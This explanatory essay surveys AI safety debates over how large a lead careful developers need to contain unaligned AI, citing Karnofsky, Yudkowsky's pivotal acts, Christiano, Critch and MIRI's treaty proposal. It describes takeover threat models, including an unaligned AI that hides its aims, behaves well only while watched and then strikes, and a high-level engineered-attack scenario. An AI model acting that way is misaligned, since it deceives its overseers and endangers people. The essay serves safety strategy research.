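# How large a lead is needed to contain an unaligned AI: the pessimist, middle and optimist estimates

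## What containment and a lead mean

An unaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend and would resist correction. If it were powerful enough, it could take control from humans or kill them. Much of the writing on this danger is about how to build aligned AI. A smaller part is about what to do if one developer knows how, since others could still build an unaligned AI and someone would have to stop them or survive what they built.

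The simplest case has two developers: a careful one, which accepts real delay and expense to reduce the risk of building an unaligned AI, and a reckless one, which does not. The careful developer is some months ahead, so for a while it has AI that its rival cannot match. Whether those months are enough depends on what the careful developer must do in that time. Published answers range from no lead being enough by itself to hardly any lead being necessary.

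*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares AI developers to players racing across mined ground. Each hopes to be in front, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine, and a single mine can endanger them all. (Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic.) The comparison assumes that AI able to do essentially everything humans do to advance science and technology could arrive this century, and that it could well end up with dangerous aims of its own unless its developers make a large extra effort. It also assumes that developers may find it hard to tell whether they have done enough, because an AI that they penalise for behaving badly may learn to behave well only while they can stop it.

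If careful developers don't build advanced AI at all, the most powerful systems will probably belong to reckless ones. Karnofsky therefore wants careful developers to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough that they don't cause a disaster themselves.

His basic hope is that at any given time the careful parties together have the power to *contain* the reckless ones, either by stopping them from deploying an unaligned AI or by stopping a deployed one from causing a catastrophe. In AI safety, "containment" can also mean locking an AI inside its own developer's computers, but here it refers to measures against other developers' systems.

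The first part is prevention. Karnofsky imagines it starting with tests for dangerous AI, then voluntary commitments by the leading companies, and finally regulation and treaties that governments enforce. The United States already watches other countries for signs of nuclear weapons work without asking their permission, and might respond with anything from sanctions to military attack. Governments could treat large AI projects the same way. The second part is defence. Safe AIs could find and patch security holes before an unaligned AI exploits them, and an unaligned AI would have more trouble making money or gaining allies if it had to compete with many safe AIs of similar ability.

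Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, compares the choice to how societies deal with murder. They hunt down murderers because body armour for everyone is not feasible, although a world in which violent crime could not succeed would be better. The comparison is slightly imperfect, since the police mostly catch murderers after the murder. If an AI could kill everyone, prevention on its own would have to stop it before its first offence, every time. Defence can tolerate an escape, but only if the defenders can handle the AI that escapes.

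### Counting a lead

The lead is the time between careful developers reaching a given level of capability and a reckless developer reaching it. Months are a convenient unit, but when the reckless developer reaches that level, the careful developers will rely on having better AI or more chips, money and allies. The lead can therefore also be measured in capability or resources.

The length of a lead in months doesn't determine how much better the leader's AI is than its rival's, or how their chip counts compare. Suppose a careful developer reaches some level of capability in January and a reckless one reaches it in July, so the lead is six months. By July, the careful developer's newest AI may be slightly better than its rival's or far better, depending on how quickly AI improved in the meantime. It may also be running on ten times as many chips, or a tenth as many.

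Theft can also suddenly end a lead by one measure but not by others. An AI consists largely of its *weights*, the very long list of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run a copy fairly cheaply. Karnofsky points out that stealing the weights is tantamount to stealing the AI, and that keeping out a state's hackers may take far better security than a company would normally aim for. Such a theft ends the careful developer's lead in time, at least for that model, but the developer still has its chips and its customers.

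Not all writers measure a lead in the same unit, so their estimates are less comparable than they look. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, uses calendar time. He expects that two years after the leading developer has AI able to destroy the world, five others will have it too. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, uses resources. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would gain them about as much influence. If that holds, a head start matters mainly because it can leave the careful side with the larger share of resources.

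The lead that matters is the one the most advanced careful developer has over the most advanced reckless one. This often differs from the gap between first and second place, which is easy to look up. If a careful developer is in front, a second careful developer is three months behind, and a reckless one is fourteen months behind, the lead is fourteen months. If the second developer is reckless, the lead is three months. If the developer in front is reckless, the careful developers have no lead and must defend themselves from behind, if they can.

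How much a lead helps also depends on whether the careful developers cooperate. Karnofsky describes two companies that would both love to go slowly, but each hurries because it fears the other will be less cautious. Two such companies could waste most of a fourteen-month lead racing each other, but if they make a deal or merge, they can spend that time on safety.

A careful developer can still fail to align its AI, and developers are poor judges of whether their own AI is safe. Karnofsky warns that each will be biased towards thinking its own systems are safer than other people's. *AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author was Kokotajlo, has an ending in which the leading company wrongly believes it has solved the alignment problem. No lead helps in that case, because the AI that was supposed to contain the danger is itself dangerous. There is also more than one reckless developer to worry about.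 Yudkowsky expects weaker and weaker actors to become able to build dangerous AI as chips and algorithms improve, so the lead over the first reckless developer determines when the danger begins but has little bearing on how long it lasts.

### Takeoff, the offence-defence balance and the alignment tax

Three quantities do most of the work in arguments about how long a lead has to be.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts weeks or months and slow if it lasts years. A lead of a few months is a wide gap in capability during a fast takeoff and a narrow one during a slow takeoff, because AI improves more in those months when takeoff is fast. A fast takeoff therefore helps whoever is ahead, whether or not they are careful. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* starts from the view that takeoff will be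 fast, holding that once AI can do science and engineering in a general way, it is likely to vastly outperform humans, either immediately or very quickly.

The *offence-defence balance* is how much capability or resource a defender needs to offset a given amount held by an attacker. For example, graffiti that takes a minute to spray on a wall can take an afternoon to scrub off. If AI favours the attacker that strongly, careful developers could have several times the reckless developer's resources and still suffer a catastrophe. Karnofsky takes this possibility seriously. It would rule out the second part of containment, so the careful developers would have to rely on the first and stop nearly every dangerous deployment in the world.

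The *alignment tax* is the extra time or computing power a developer needs to make an AI safe, or the performance the AI loses as a result. If the tax were low, careful developers would lose little of their lead, but they would still have reckless developers to contain. Karnofsky considers a world in which safe, powerful AI takes only about 10% more effort than the dangerous kind, and still finds it nerve-wracking, because so many different players might try to build AI without putting in the extra 10%.

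An exchange from July 2025 shows how these quantities interact. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defenders could survive a hostile AI if they had comparably advanced technology. Kokotajlo replied that takeoff would be so quick that he feared aligned AIs six months behind an unaligned one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the front, but he expected the alignment tax to set a careful company back by more than that. Tom Davidson, in the same thread, thought six months behind seemed fine, since both an AI takeover and building physical defences at scale would take years. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how much a six-month lag matters when the outcome depends on factories and physical defences as well as software. Both were giving their judgment in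 a comment thread, and neither offered a calculation.

### What the months have to cover

The careful developers must first make their own AI safe. Karnofsky thinks making an AI safe enough to sell could take much less effort, and a different kind of effort, than making one that carries no hidden risk of global catastrophe. Ordinary training can remove the bad behaviour that customers would notice, but it might also teach an AI to hide its aims. To rule this out, a developer needs other methods, such as using some AIs to check others or examining the system's inner workings directly, and it cannot know beforehand how long they will take. The *remaining lead* is what is left of the lead after this work.

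A safe AI that stays in the laboratory does not stop other projects from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is safe too, but owning one does not prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later. The lead must therefore also allow time to put prevention or defence in place outside the laboratory. Prevention requires monitoring that finds dangerous projects and an authority able to close them, while defence requires software, infrastructure and institutions that can withstand an attack.

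In a hypothetical case, careful developers have a twelve-month lead and spend five months making their AI safe, so their remaining lead is seven months. If defences take eight months to put in place, the developers are one month short. If they can do two months of that work while still making their AI safe, they have a month to spare. Such overlap is realistic, because companies can improve their security, and governments can work out how to monitor AI projects, before anyone has a powerful and safe AI to help them.

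The careful side must then stay strong enough for as long as the danger lasts. The reckless developer keeps improving its AI after it reaches the level that the careful developers reached a year earlier, so they have to keep improving theirs. Safety methods that worked on one generation of AI may fail on a more capable one, so the careful developers may have to bear the alignment tax repeatedly. This period ends only when the risk of anyone deploying an unaligned AI has become very low, which could take much longer than the original lead.

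Karnofsky lists six kinds of work for careful developers and governments. Research on alignment, and on measuring and demonstrating the danger, mostly uses up the time that a lead provides. Deals to avoid races stop developers from wasting that time, and selective sharing of information keeps reckless developers from catching up. Global monitoring and the deployment of safe AI for defence are the measures that contain unaligned AI. A developer that is short of time can therefore try to influence the size of its lead as well as decide how to use it.

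### Three families of answers

Yudkowsky holds that no lead is enough unless the leading developer uses it for a *pivotal act*, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Karnofsky takes a middle position, working with a case in which the leading company has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. Greenblatt (2025) also belongs in the middle, and his *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* sets out plans for progressively less political will and less lead time to spend on safety. Buterin thinks that many well-equipped defenders could do without much of a lead, and Davidson leans towards this view. Kokotajlo doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. He thinks offence generally beats defence with AI, but he hopes for international coordination over AI development, with no single project in command.

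"Pessimist" and "optimist" here describe how large a lead someone thinks is necessary, not how well they expect things to go. Buterin, an optimist in this sense, still regards an all-out biological war involving AI as extremely dangerous. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky told Robert Wiblin that he put roughly even odds on things going well even if humanity stayed reckless, and that humanity was taking far more risk than it should.

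| Position | Lead thought necessary | Held by | Assumption it leans on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | No lead is enough unless the leader uses it to stop every rival | Yudkowsky | An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop the others |
| Middle | A few months to about two years | Karnofsky; Greenblatt, with plans for several lengths of lead | Careful developers can turn a head start into safe AI that stays ahead of reckless developers' AI |
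| Optimist | Almost none, if many defenders are active | Buterin; Davidson in part | Defenders will have comparably powerful technology, and with it defence can hold |

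## The view that no lead is enough without a pivotal act

How long a lead has to be depends on whether careful developers have to stop every rival. If they do, the lead is only the time available to stop them. Otherwise, developers can use the lead to gradually improve their own AI and everyone's defences, and each extra month makes the developers somewhat safer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the leading developers have to stop every rival. He argues this in points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone.

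### The argument

Yudkowsky expects that, as chips and better algorithms spread, five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. Even if the most powerful developers all agreed to hold back, he thinks this would only postpone the danger. To remove it, they would have to halt progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

A harmless AI, like Yudkowsky's sponge, would not stop those rivals. The rival he usually names is Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, whose leadership he describes as openly disdainful of talk about AI safety.

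The leader would be in a better position if a weak AI could stop the rivals. People have looked for such a "pivotal weak act", but Yudkowsky argues that there isn't one. If humans could shut down every AI project themselves, they wouldn't need to wait for AI to do it. They can't, because the people running those projects don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. The AI would therefore have to do something its makers could not work out, and an AI that can do that is not safe merely because it is weak.

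This step is weaker than it looks. People often fail to do things they are able to do, because too few of them care or because the work is slow and expensive. A fairly weak AI might help, for example by making data centres cheap to inspect or by producing evidence that alarms governments. Yudkowsky thinks such efforts would not stop anyone in time. He may be right, but that is a judgment about politics and doesn't follow from the point about weak AI.

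If he is right, the leader's only remaining option is a pivotal act. It would have to carry out the act while only one or a few developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

On this view, a longer lead still helps. A developer with a three-year lead has six times as long to align its AI as one with a six-month lead, so it is more likely to be able to carry out the pivotal act. But if it spends the three years making safe products and does nothing about its rivals, they will still catch up, just as they would have after six months with the shorter lead.

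### "Burn all GPUs" as a yardstick

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the processors that developers use to train most advanced AI. He says in *AGI Ruin* that he doesn't advocate this, because tiny machines would have to hunt down GPUs worldwide, in surroundings so complicated that the AI controlling the machines would be needlessly difficult to align. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take. Every real candidate he knows of is politically unacceptable now, and he expects that to continue, so he chose an example that he could disown when people objected.

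Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how each could align a system capable of shutting down all the GPUs in the world. Many proposals fail immediately, either because the system they describe couldn't do anything so powerful or because a system that could would no longer be easy to align.

Not every pivotal act would destroy property on a mass scale. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, suggested one that would not in the discussion under Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A developer could use AGI to create accurate software copies of human brains, then run thousands of copies of its best thinkers at high speed. These copies could track AGI projects around the world and intervene in particular ones before anything dangerous happened. One group would still be able to watch every other developer and step in.

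Any pivotal act also has to keep working. If a developer burned every GPU once and left the factories standing, the factories would make more, and the world would face the same danger again some years later.

### Why the length of the lead drops out

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives different intervals before the next developer destroys the world: six months in some places, one or two years in others, and "six months or three years" in one sentence. He doesn't derive any of these figures, and his conclusion doesn't depend on them, because he considers a rival that arrives after three years as deadly as one that arrives after six months. Proof that the leading company was much further ahead than he assumed would therefore not change his mind.

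To refute this conclusion, someone would have to show that the careful side could, in a limited time, make a rival's unaligned AI survivable without having to stop every rival. Any lead longer than that time would then be enough. Yudkowsky has two main reasons for thinking this is impossible.

One is a fast takeoff. He points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after a day or so of playing against itself. He sees no reason for human ability or learning speed to limit AGI either. If AI improves that quickly, there will be little time when it can strengthen the world's defences but cannot yet defeat them.

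The other is that offence beats defence. When a rival's AI goes wrong, the leader still has its own aligned AI, which might protect people. Yudkowsky's picture of an attack leaves it little chance. The unaligned AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds self-replicating machines that spread through the atmosphere into people's bodies and all strike at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful AI could do. Defenders who learned of such an attack only when it struck would have no time to use their AI, however good it was. (The researcher Steven Byrnes has examined the problem of defence in more detail.)

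Yudkowsky's third premise, that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", makes the pivotal act itself hard to carry out. That try is the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everyone if it were unaligned. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from a failure that kills them. They also can't practise the act, because people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all the GPUs. Yudkowsky thinks either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a terrible challenge for humanity, and he expects humanity to face both the deadline and the single try.

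He thinks alignment is possible in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with the simple methods that work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The careful developers would then need only a modest lead. He doubts that any lead they are likely to have without the textbook would be long enough.

He also sets a low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He accepts that risk, which would be monstrous if there were a safer option, because he thinks the alternative is the near-certain death of everyone. Most of his critics reject that comparison because they think careful developers have other ways to reduce the danger.

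### Christiano's alternative to a single act

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees with much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that AI could seize power abruptly and that alignment must work on the first critical try. He also expects AI to make the world unrecognisable within years, possibly months, of its first large effects. But he thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided.

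He thinks aligned AI can reduce the danger piece by piece, so no single measure has to stop every rival. It can speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly how risky unaligned AI would be. It can also use up the "free energy" in the world, by which he means the opportunities that an unaligned AI could have exploited to grow explosively. If aligned AIs have already secured vulnerable computers and taken the profitable work, a new unaligned AI has fewer ways to grow.

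This depends on which abilities arrive first. Christiano expects AI to become useful for research well before it can overpower humanity with nanotechnology. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. For him to be right, the useful abilities must come first, and early enough for people to apply them. Smooth progress doesn't guarantee this, because AI could improve smoothly and still become dangerous before it is useful enough to protect anyone.

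Newer evidence on this point is not decisive. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observes that AI developers already use AI heavily in their research and that the sharp jump in capability Yudkowsky predicted has not yet come. The later the jump comes, the more alignment work people can get out of AI first. A commenter replied that the lack of a jump was unsurprising because AI research still depended on humans to supervise and evaluate the work. Another commenter reported that Christiano himself now puts only a 40% chance on a slow takeoff as he defines it, with the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one.

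Christiano also objects to the power that a pivotal act would require. A company that could force the whole world to give up powerful computers could force it to do anything else, and governments would correctly see that company as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond. A government that learned of the plan could end the company's lead at once by seizing its computers.

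He prefers ordinary political persuasion. He admits that getting governments to restrict AI tightly would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival. He says he states most of his disagreements without argument, so the list is better evidence of where the two men differ than of who is right.

Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could check an AI's plan for a pivotal act. Christiano replies that in almost every field, verifying a solution is far easier than producing one. In the 2026 discussion, a commenter answered that even if people could in principle understand a design for GPU-burning nanotechnology, they might need months or years to make sure it attacked only GPUs. A six-month lead would be too short if checking took a year.

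### The harm of planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is concerned with what happens long before anyone attempts a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he says he has met at least a dozen people who seriously believe that the first company with AGI should forcibly shut down all the others, perhaps by hacking their systems, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running mass media campaigns against them or threatening them.

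He expects a company with this plan to damage itself. It would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its staff would begin to suspect one another of not supporting the plan. If it got a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves, and might do something rash.

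Critch also expects the plan to make rivals race. Staff change jobs, so other companies would find out about it, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to get ahead. If he is right, a developer that plans a pivotal act reduces its own lead, which it needs to carry out the act.

Critch accepts two of the premises behind the plan: that AGI could cause extinction if its makers don't align it very carefully, and that someone will probably build an unsafe one eventually if the world lets other projects continue. He denies that the leading company must therefore attack the rest. He argues that well before the company has AGI, it will probably develop AI capabilities that startle people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and they can then help bring in regulation. Critch even wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware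 in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

The most direct reply in the comments was that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter argued that telling a worried developer that stopping rivals is the United Nations' job doesn't help if the developer has no way to make the United Nations care. In the commenter's view, people who favour pivotal acts disagree with Critch because they are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, not because they have made a logical error. But the commenter agreed with him about the downsides of advocating aggressive unilateral action.

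Another commenter questioned a premise that Critch and Yudkowsky share, that one unsafe AGI would probably be enough to cause extinction even if a safe one already existed. The commenter argued that the safe AI would start with a lead and might extend it, so an attacker's advantage would have to be especially large to overcome that lead. But the commenter also noted that the time and money spent on safety might let a less cautious project overtake the safe one.

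### Pivotal processes

Two months later Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak AI could make the world safe in a single act, and he takes this as a reason not to rely on a single actor. In his view, humanity still needs to change course, but many institutions could each carry out part of the change.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse devices shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a *pivotal process* if some governments and companies designed the devices and others installed them in their own territory. He claims that the pivotal process is safer and more practical, because the change comes in pieces and nobody has to fear that one laboratory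 is about to take over, but he doesn't predict that people will manage to coordinate like this.

In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky replied that the proposal seemed less frightening than his own only because it was vague. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence would follow if a country refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are. His questions are fair, but governments answer similar ones whenever they agree on inspections and penalties, so the questions don't show that a shared system must be as dangerous as one company's private system.

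One commenter argued that engineers can already make some computers practically impossible to hack by giving them fixed code and very few inputs. Another doubted that this would work for a system that looks for rogue AI, because it would have to take in a lot of information and accept regular updates, both of which give an intruder a way in.

Bensinger defended pivotal acts at more length. He had no objection to Critch's processes, and said developers should choose one if it turned out to be the most likely to succeed. But he objected to making pivotal acts taboo, because humanity might need one and would then have to rush into it unprepared. He also said that "safer" can mean either causing less harm oneself or reducing harm overall. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing caused much more harm.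 Similarly, a company that renounces pivotal acts becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may leave the world more exposed to a disaster caused by someone else.

Bensinger expects that once a group works out how to build AGI, some AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process is finished first. He also expects cautious projects to be slower than reckless ones, so unnecessary delays to the cautious ones, including extra rounds of consultation, look suicidal to him.

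Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that the idea of a pivotal act makes people overlook gradual improvements. A programme with an 80% chance of persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously would not count as a pivotal act, but several such programmes together might change the outcome. Kulveit estimated a chance of about 2 to 5% that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution.

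Kulveit traced the disagreement to two beliefs. He argued that people who expect sudden changes look for sudden solutions, and that people who think disaster is almost certain will accept a gamble that others would refuse. Bensinger rejected both descriptions. He compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock rather than a desperate gamble. He expected a sudden change because he thought AGI would contain new kinds of thinking that, like human thinking, could be applied to all the sciences at once, not because he expected sudden change in general. Kulveit answered that arguments about AI systems that don't exist yet depend heavily on the intuitions of whoever makes them.

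A hypothetical calculation shows when gradual measures could replace a single act. Say the careful developers start with a lead of *L* months, and each month they spend on security, monitoring and regulation delays the first reckless deployment by *r* months. Their total time *T* is then the original lead plus the delay they gain along the way:

*T* = *L* + *rT*, so *T* = *L* / (1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1.

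With a twelve-month lead, they have twenty-four months if *r* = 0.5 and ten years if *r* = 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the deadline moves away at least as fast as they approach it, and they never need a pivotal act. Yudkowsky in effect holds that *r* is close to zero for anything governments would tolerate, while Critch and Kulveit are more hopeful. None of them gives a value for *r*, and it would probably fall over time, since delays become harder to obtain as dangerous AI gets cheaper to build.

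Some researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sided with the critics. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collected the views of eight people on the alignment team, who were not speaking for the company. A team member commented that most of them thought it unlikely that a small group would need to change everything with one discrete action. The sample is small, and the company was itself building advanced AI.

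### MIRI's proposal to halt everyone

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all intellectual work, will cause human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like today's techniques and understanding. If they are right, even the most careful leader can't carry out a pivotal act, because its own AI would kill everyone. A longer lead would help only if the leader used it to wait until people understood alignment far better.

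Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), governance researchers at the institute, have drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. No company would then need a sufficient lead, because no company would be racing. The United States would also have to give up its present lead in AI, which their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, lists among the drawbacks.

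They think a halt has to be worldwide because existing leads are short. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures are close to the intervals in *AGI Ruin*, but they measure how long others would take to match today's best AI. They consider it unclear how much further away superintelligence is.

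The treaty would limit the computation used to train an AI, measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would track down existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Members could respond to those who broke the rules or stayed outside the treaty with diplomacy and sanctions first, and then, if necessary, disrupt their projects by other means.

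The treaty would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued, then in a little over four years a developer could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP with only 10²², which the treaty would not monitor. A single breakthrough could shorten this further. The paper attributes about two years' worth of progress to the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models.

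Scher and colleagues set out the assumptions that separate their plan from less drastic ones:

| Less drastic plan | What the treaty's authors assume |
|---|---|
| Wait, and pause when AI becomes dangerous | Nobody can reliably predict when that will be, and once a dangerous AI exists, governments must control its use as well as its training |
| Limit computation but leave research free | Better algorithms would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous |
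| Pause for about five years | This might reduce the risk substantially, but alignment could take much longer |
| Have AI do the alignment research | Early AIs may be unable to solve the problem or may be unaligned themselves, and more capable ones are more dangerous |
| Monitor only new chips, or chips that owners volunteer | A hidden stock of old chips could be enough, and some owners would refuse to take part |
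| Build defences and adapt | At least one new technology will almost certainly be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against |

The assumption about defence carries over most directly from Yudkowsky's 2022 argument. The paper adds that even where defence would eventually win, attackers might act first. For example, AI might be able to break into critical computer systems before anyone has used AI to secure them. Someone who expects defenders to keep up has much less reason to want a worldwide halt.

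The treaty is also easier to support than a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act assumes that disaster is nearly certain without one. The paper proposing the treaty argues that a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that people who don't fear unaligned AI might still want one to prevent mass unemployment or the misuse of AI. The treaty relies on governments rather than on one company with overwhelming power, so it avoids much of what Christiano and Critch objected to.

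MIRI still has to persuade those governments, and its treaty proposal acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist yet. The proposal therefore suggests starting with smaller steps, such as measures to build trust between countries. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* thought MIRI was neglecting technical experts. Many of them already agree that the risk is real, but a treaty also depends on their agreeing that an indefinite halt is better than working as hard as possible on alignment. The commenter thought researchers outside MIRI were making the stronger technical arguments.

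A lead would still matter under a treaty, because the other members would need time to react if a country broke it. The draft lets countries keep their AI chips so that people can go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country which abandoned the agreement might therefore be able to build superintelligence before the others could intervene. If the members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version because they expect good monitoring, backed by the will to enforce the rules, to be enough.

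## Turning months of lead into a capability gap

Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States has a six-month lead over China in AI. A lead of that length could be a slight advantage or an overwhelming one, depending on how much AI improves in six months.

A formula makes this easier to see. It is a rough simplification, and none of the writers discussed here proposed it. Suppose that capability doubles every *D* months and that the careful developers have a remaining lead of *r* months. (In the earlier calculation about delaying rivals, *r* meant the delay gained each month.) Their AI is then ahead of the reckless developer's by this ratio:

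capability ratio = 2^(*r*/*D*)

| Remaining lead | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

Three months of lead in the fastest case are worth as much as three years in the slowest.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano suggested counting AI as twice as capable when it can do twice as much for the same money. A ratio of 1.2 is then like having 20% more staff, and a rival could cancel it by running 20% more chips. To cancel a ratio of 8, the rival would need eight times as many chips. The ratio may understate the leader's advantage, though, because extra chips don't help if the better AI can do things that no number of worse ones could.

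The formula also assumes that growth is exponential, with every doubling taking the same time. Christiano expects the doublings to speed up as AI does more of the work of improving AI. Suppose the first takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. A three-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.2 at the start. The ratio reaches 2 after twenty-one months and 2.8 six weeks later, although the rival is still three months behind. If progress slowed down instead, the ratio would shrink over time for the same three-month lead.

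A more serious problem is that no benchmark measures an AI's overall power to attack or defend. Tests of mathematics or programming may be a poor guide, since an AI that lags in mathematics could still be very good at breaking into computers. Attacks also tend to become possible once an AI reaches a certain threshold of capability. Once a reckless developer's AI can design a deadly virus, another AI that is eight times as capable helps the victims only if its owner has already used it to prepare. The ratio is therefore best read as a measure of how much better the leader's tools are, and is weak evidence about who would win.

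### Spare months and missing months

In a fast takeoff, each month of lead produces a larger capability gap. But some work takes about the same number of months however quickly AI improves, such as running a six-month trial of a new system, persuading governments or building factories. Better AI can shorten some of this work, but not the parts that consist of waiting.

Suppose the careful developers have a six-month lead and need nine months to install a physical defence. When the reckless developer's AI reaches the dangerous level, the defence is still three months from completion. If capability doubles once a year, that AI becomes about 1.2 times as capable in those three months, and the unfinished defence may still be of some use. If capability doubles every month, the AI becomes eight times as capable, and the defenders may be finishing a defence designed for a much weaker AI.

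If the defence had taken only three months to install, the developers would have had three months to spare, and the same ratios would have favoured them. A fast takeoff therefore makes each month of surplus or shortfall matter more. It helps careful developers if their remaining tasks are mostly software, but hurts them if they are waiting for legislation or construction.

Testing also becomes harder when capability doubles faster. If each new AI needs three months of tests, developers can test every doubling when doublings take four months or more. If capability doubles every month, it could double three times during one round of tests. The developers must either hold back their AI until the tests are finished, which uses up lead, or rely on AI they haven't tested.

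### A sudden jump or continuous progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued for years about how fast takeoff will be. Their labels can confuse newcomers because Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be moderate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

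Christiano gave Filan a more useful measure, the time between AI that has effectively doubled human productivity and AI that has made human labour obsolete. His best guess was one to five years. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that it takes only one month.

The capability gap that a six-month lead produces depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts three years, the lead covers a sixth of it, so the reckless developer will be using somewhat weaker AI of the same kind for most of the takeoff. If it lasts one month, the leader could finish the takeoff five months before its rival began.

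Christiano's case for years starts from his estimate that the cost of getting the same work from an AI halved roughly every year. When AIs become as good as human researchers at improving AI, they are at first like a second research team of the same size. Two teams are faster than one, but not hundreds of times faster, so the next halving should still take something like a year, and he doesn't see how it could take a week.

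His picture still allows for a fairly abrupt change. Suppose that human output stays fixed and AI output, which starts at an eighth of it, doubles every year. After three years the AIs produce as much as the humans, and after six years they produce eight times as much. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but AI goes from a minor helper to the main producer within a few years. A lead is also worth more later on. In this example, a developer six months ahead would have about 1.4 times the AI output of a rival with the same human staff. Its total output would be only about 5% higher than the rival's at the start of the period, but about 37% higher at the end.

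Yudkowsky agrees that weaker AI will come before stronger AI, but he denies that an AI with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average, and grows if it causes slightly more. He thinks self-improvement could have a similar threshold, so an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might appear only a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it.

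He also thinks an AI's situation can change suddenly when its abilities change only a little. An unaligned AI that can hide 95% of what it does has a reason to behave well, because its developers would probably catch it misbehaving. If it becomes able to hide everything, it has a reason to strike. Its developers might see a long period of good behaviour followed by a catastrophe, even if its ability to hide had improved quite smoothly.

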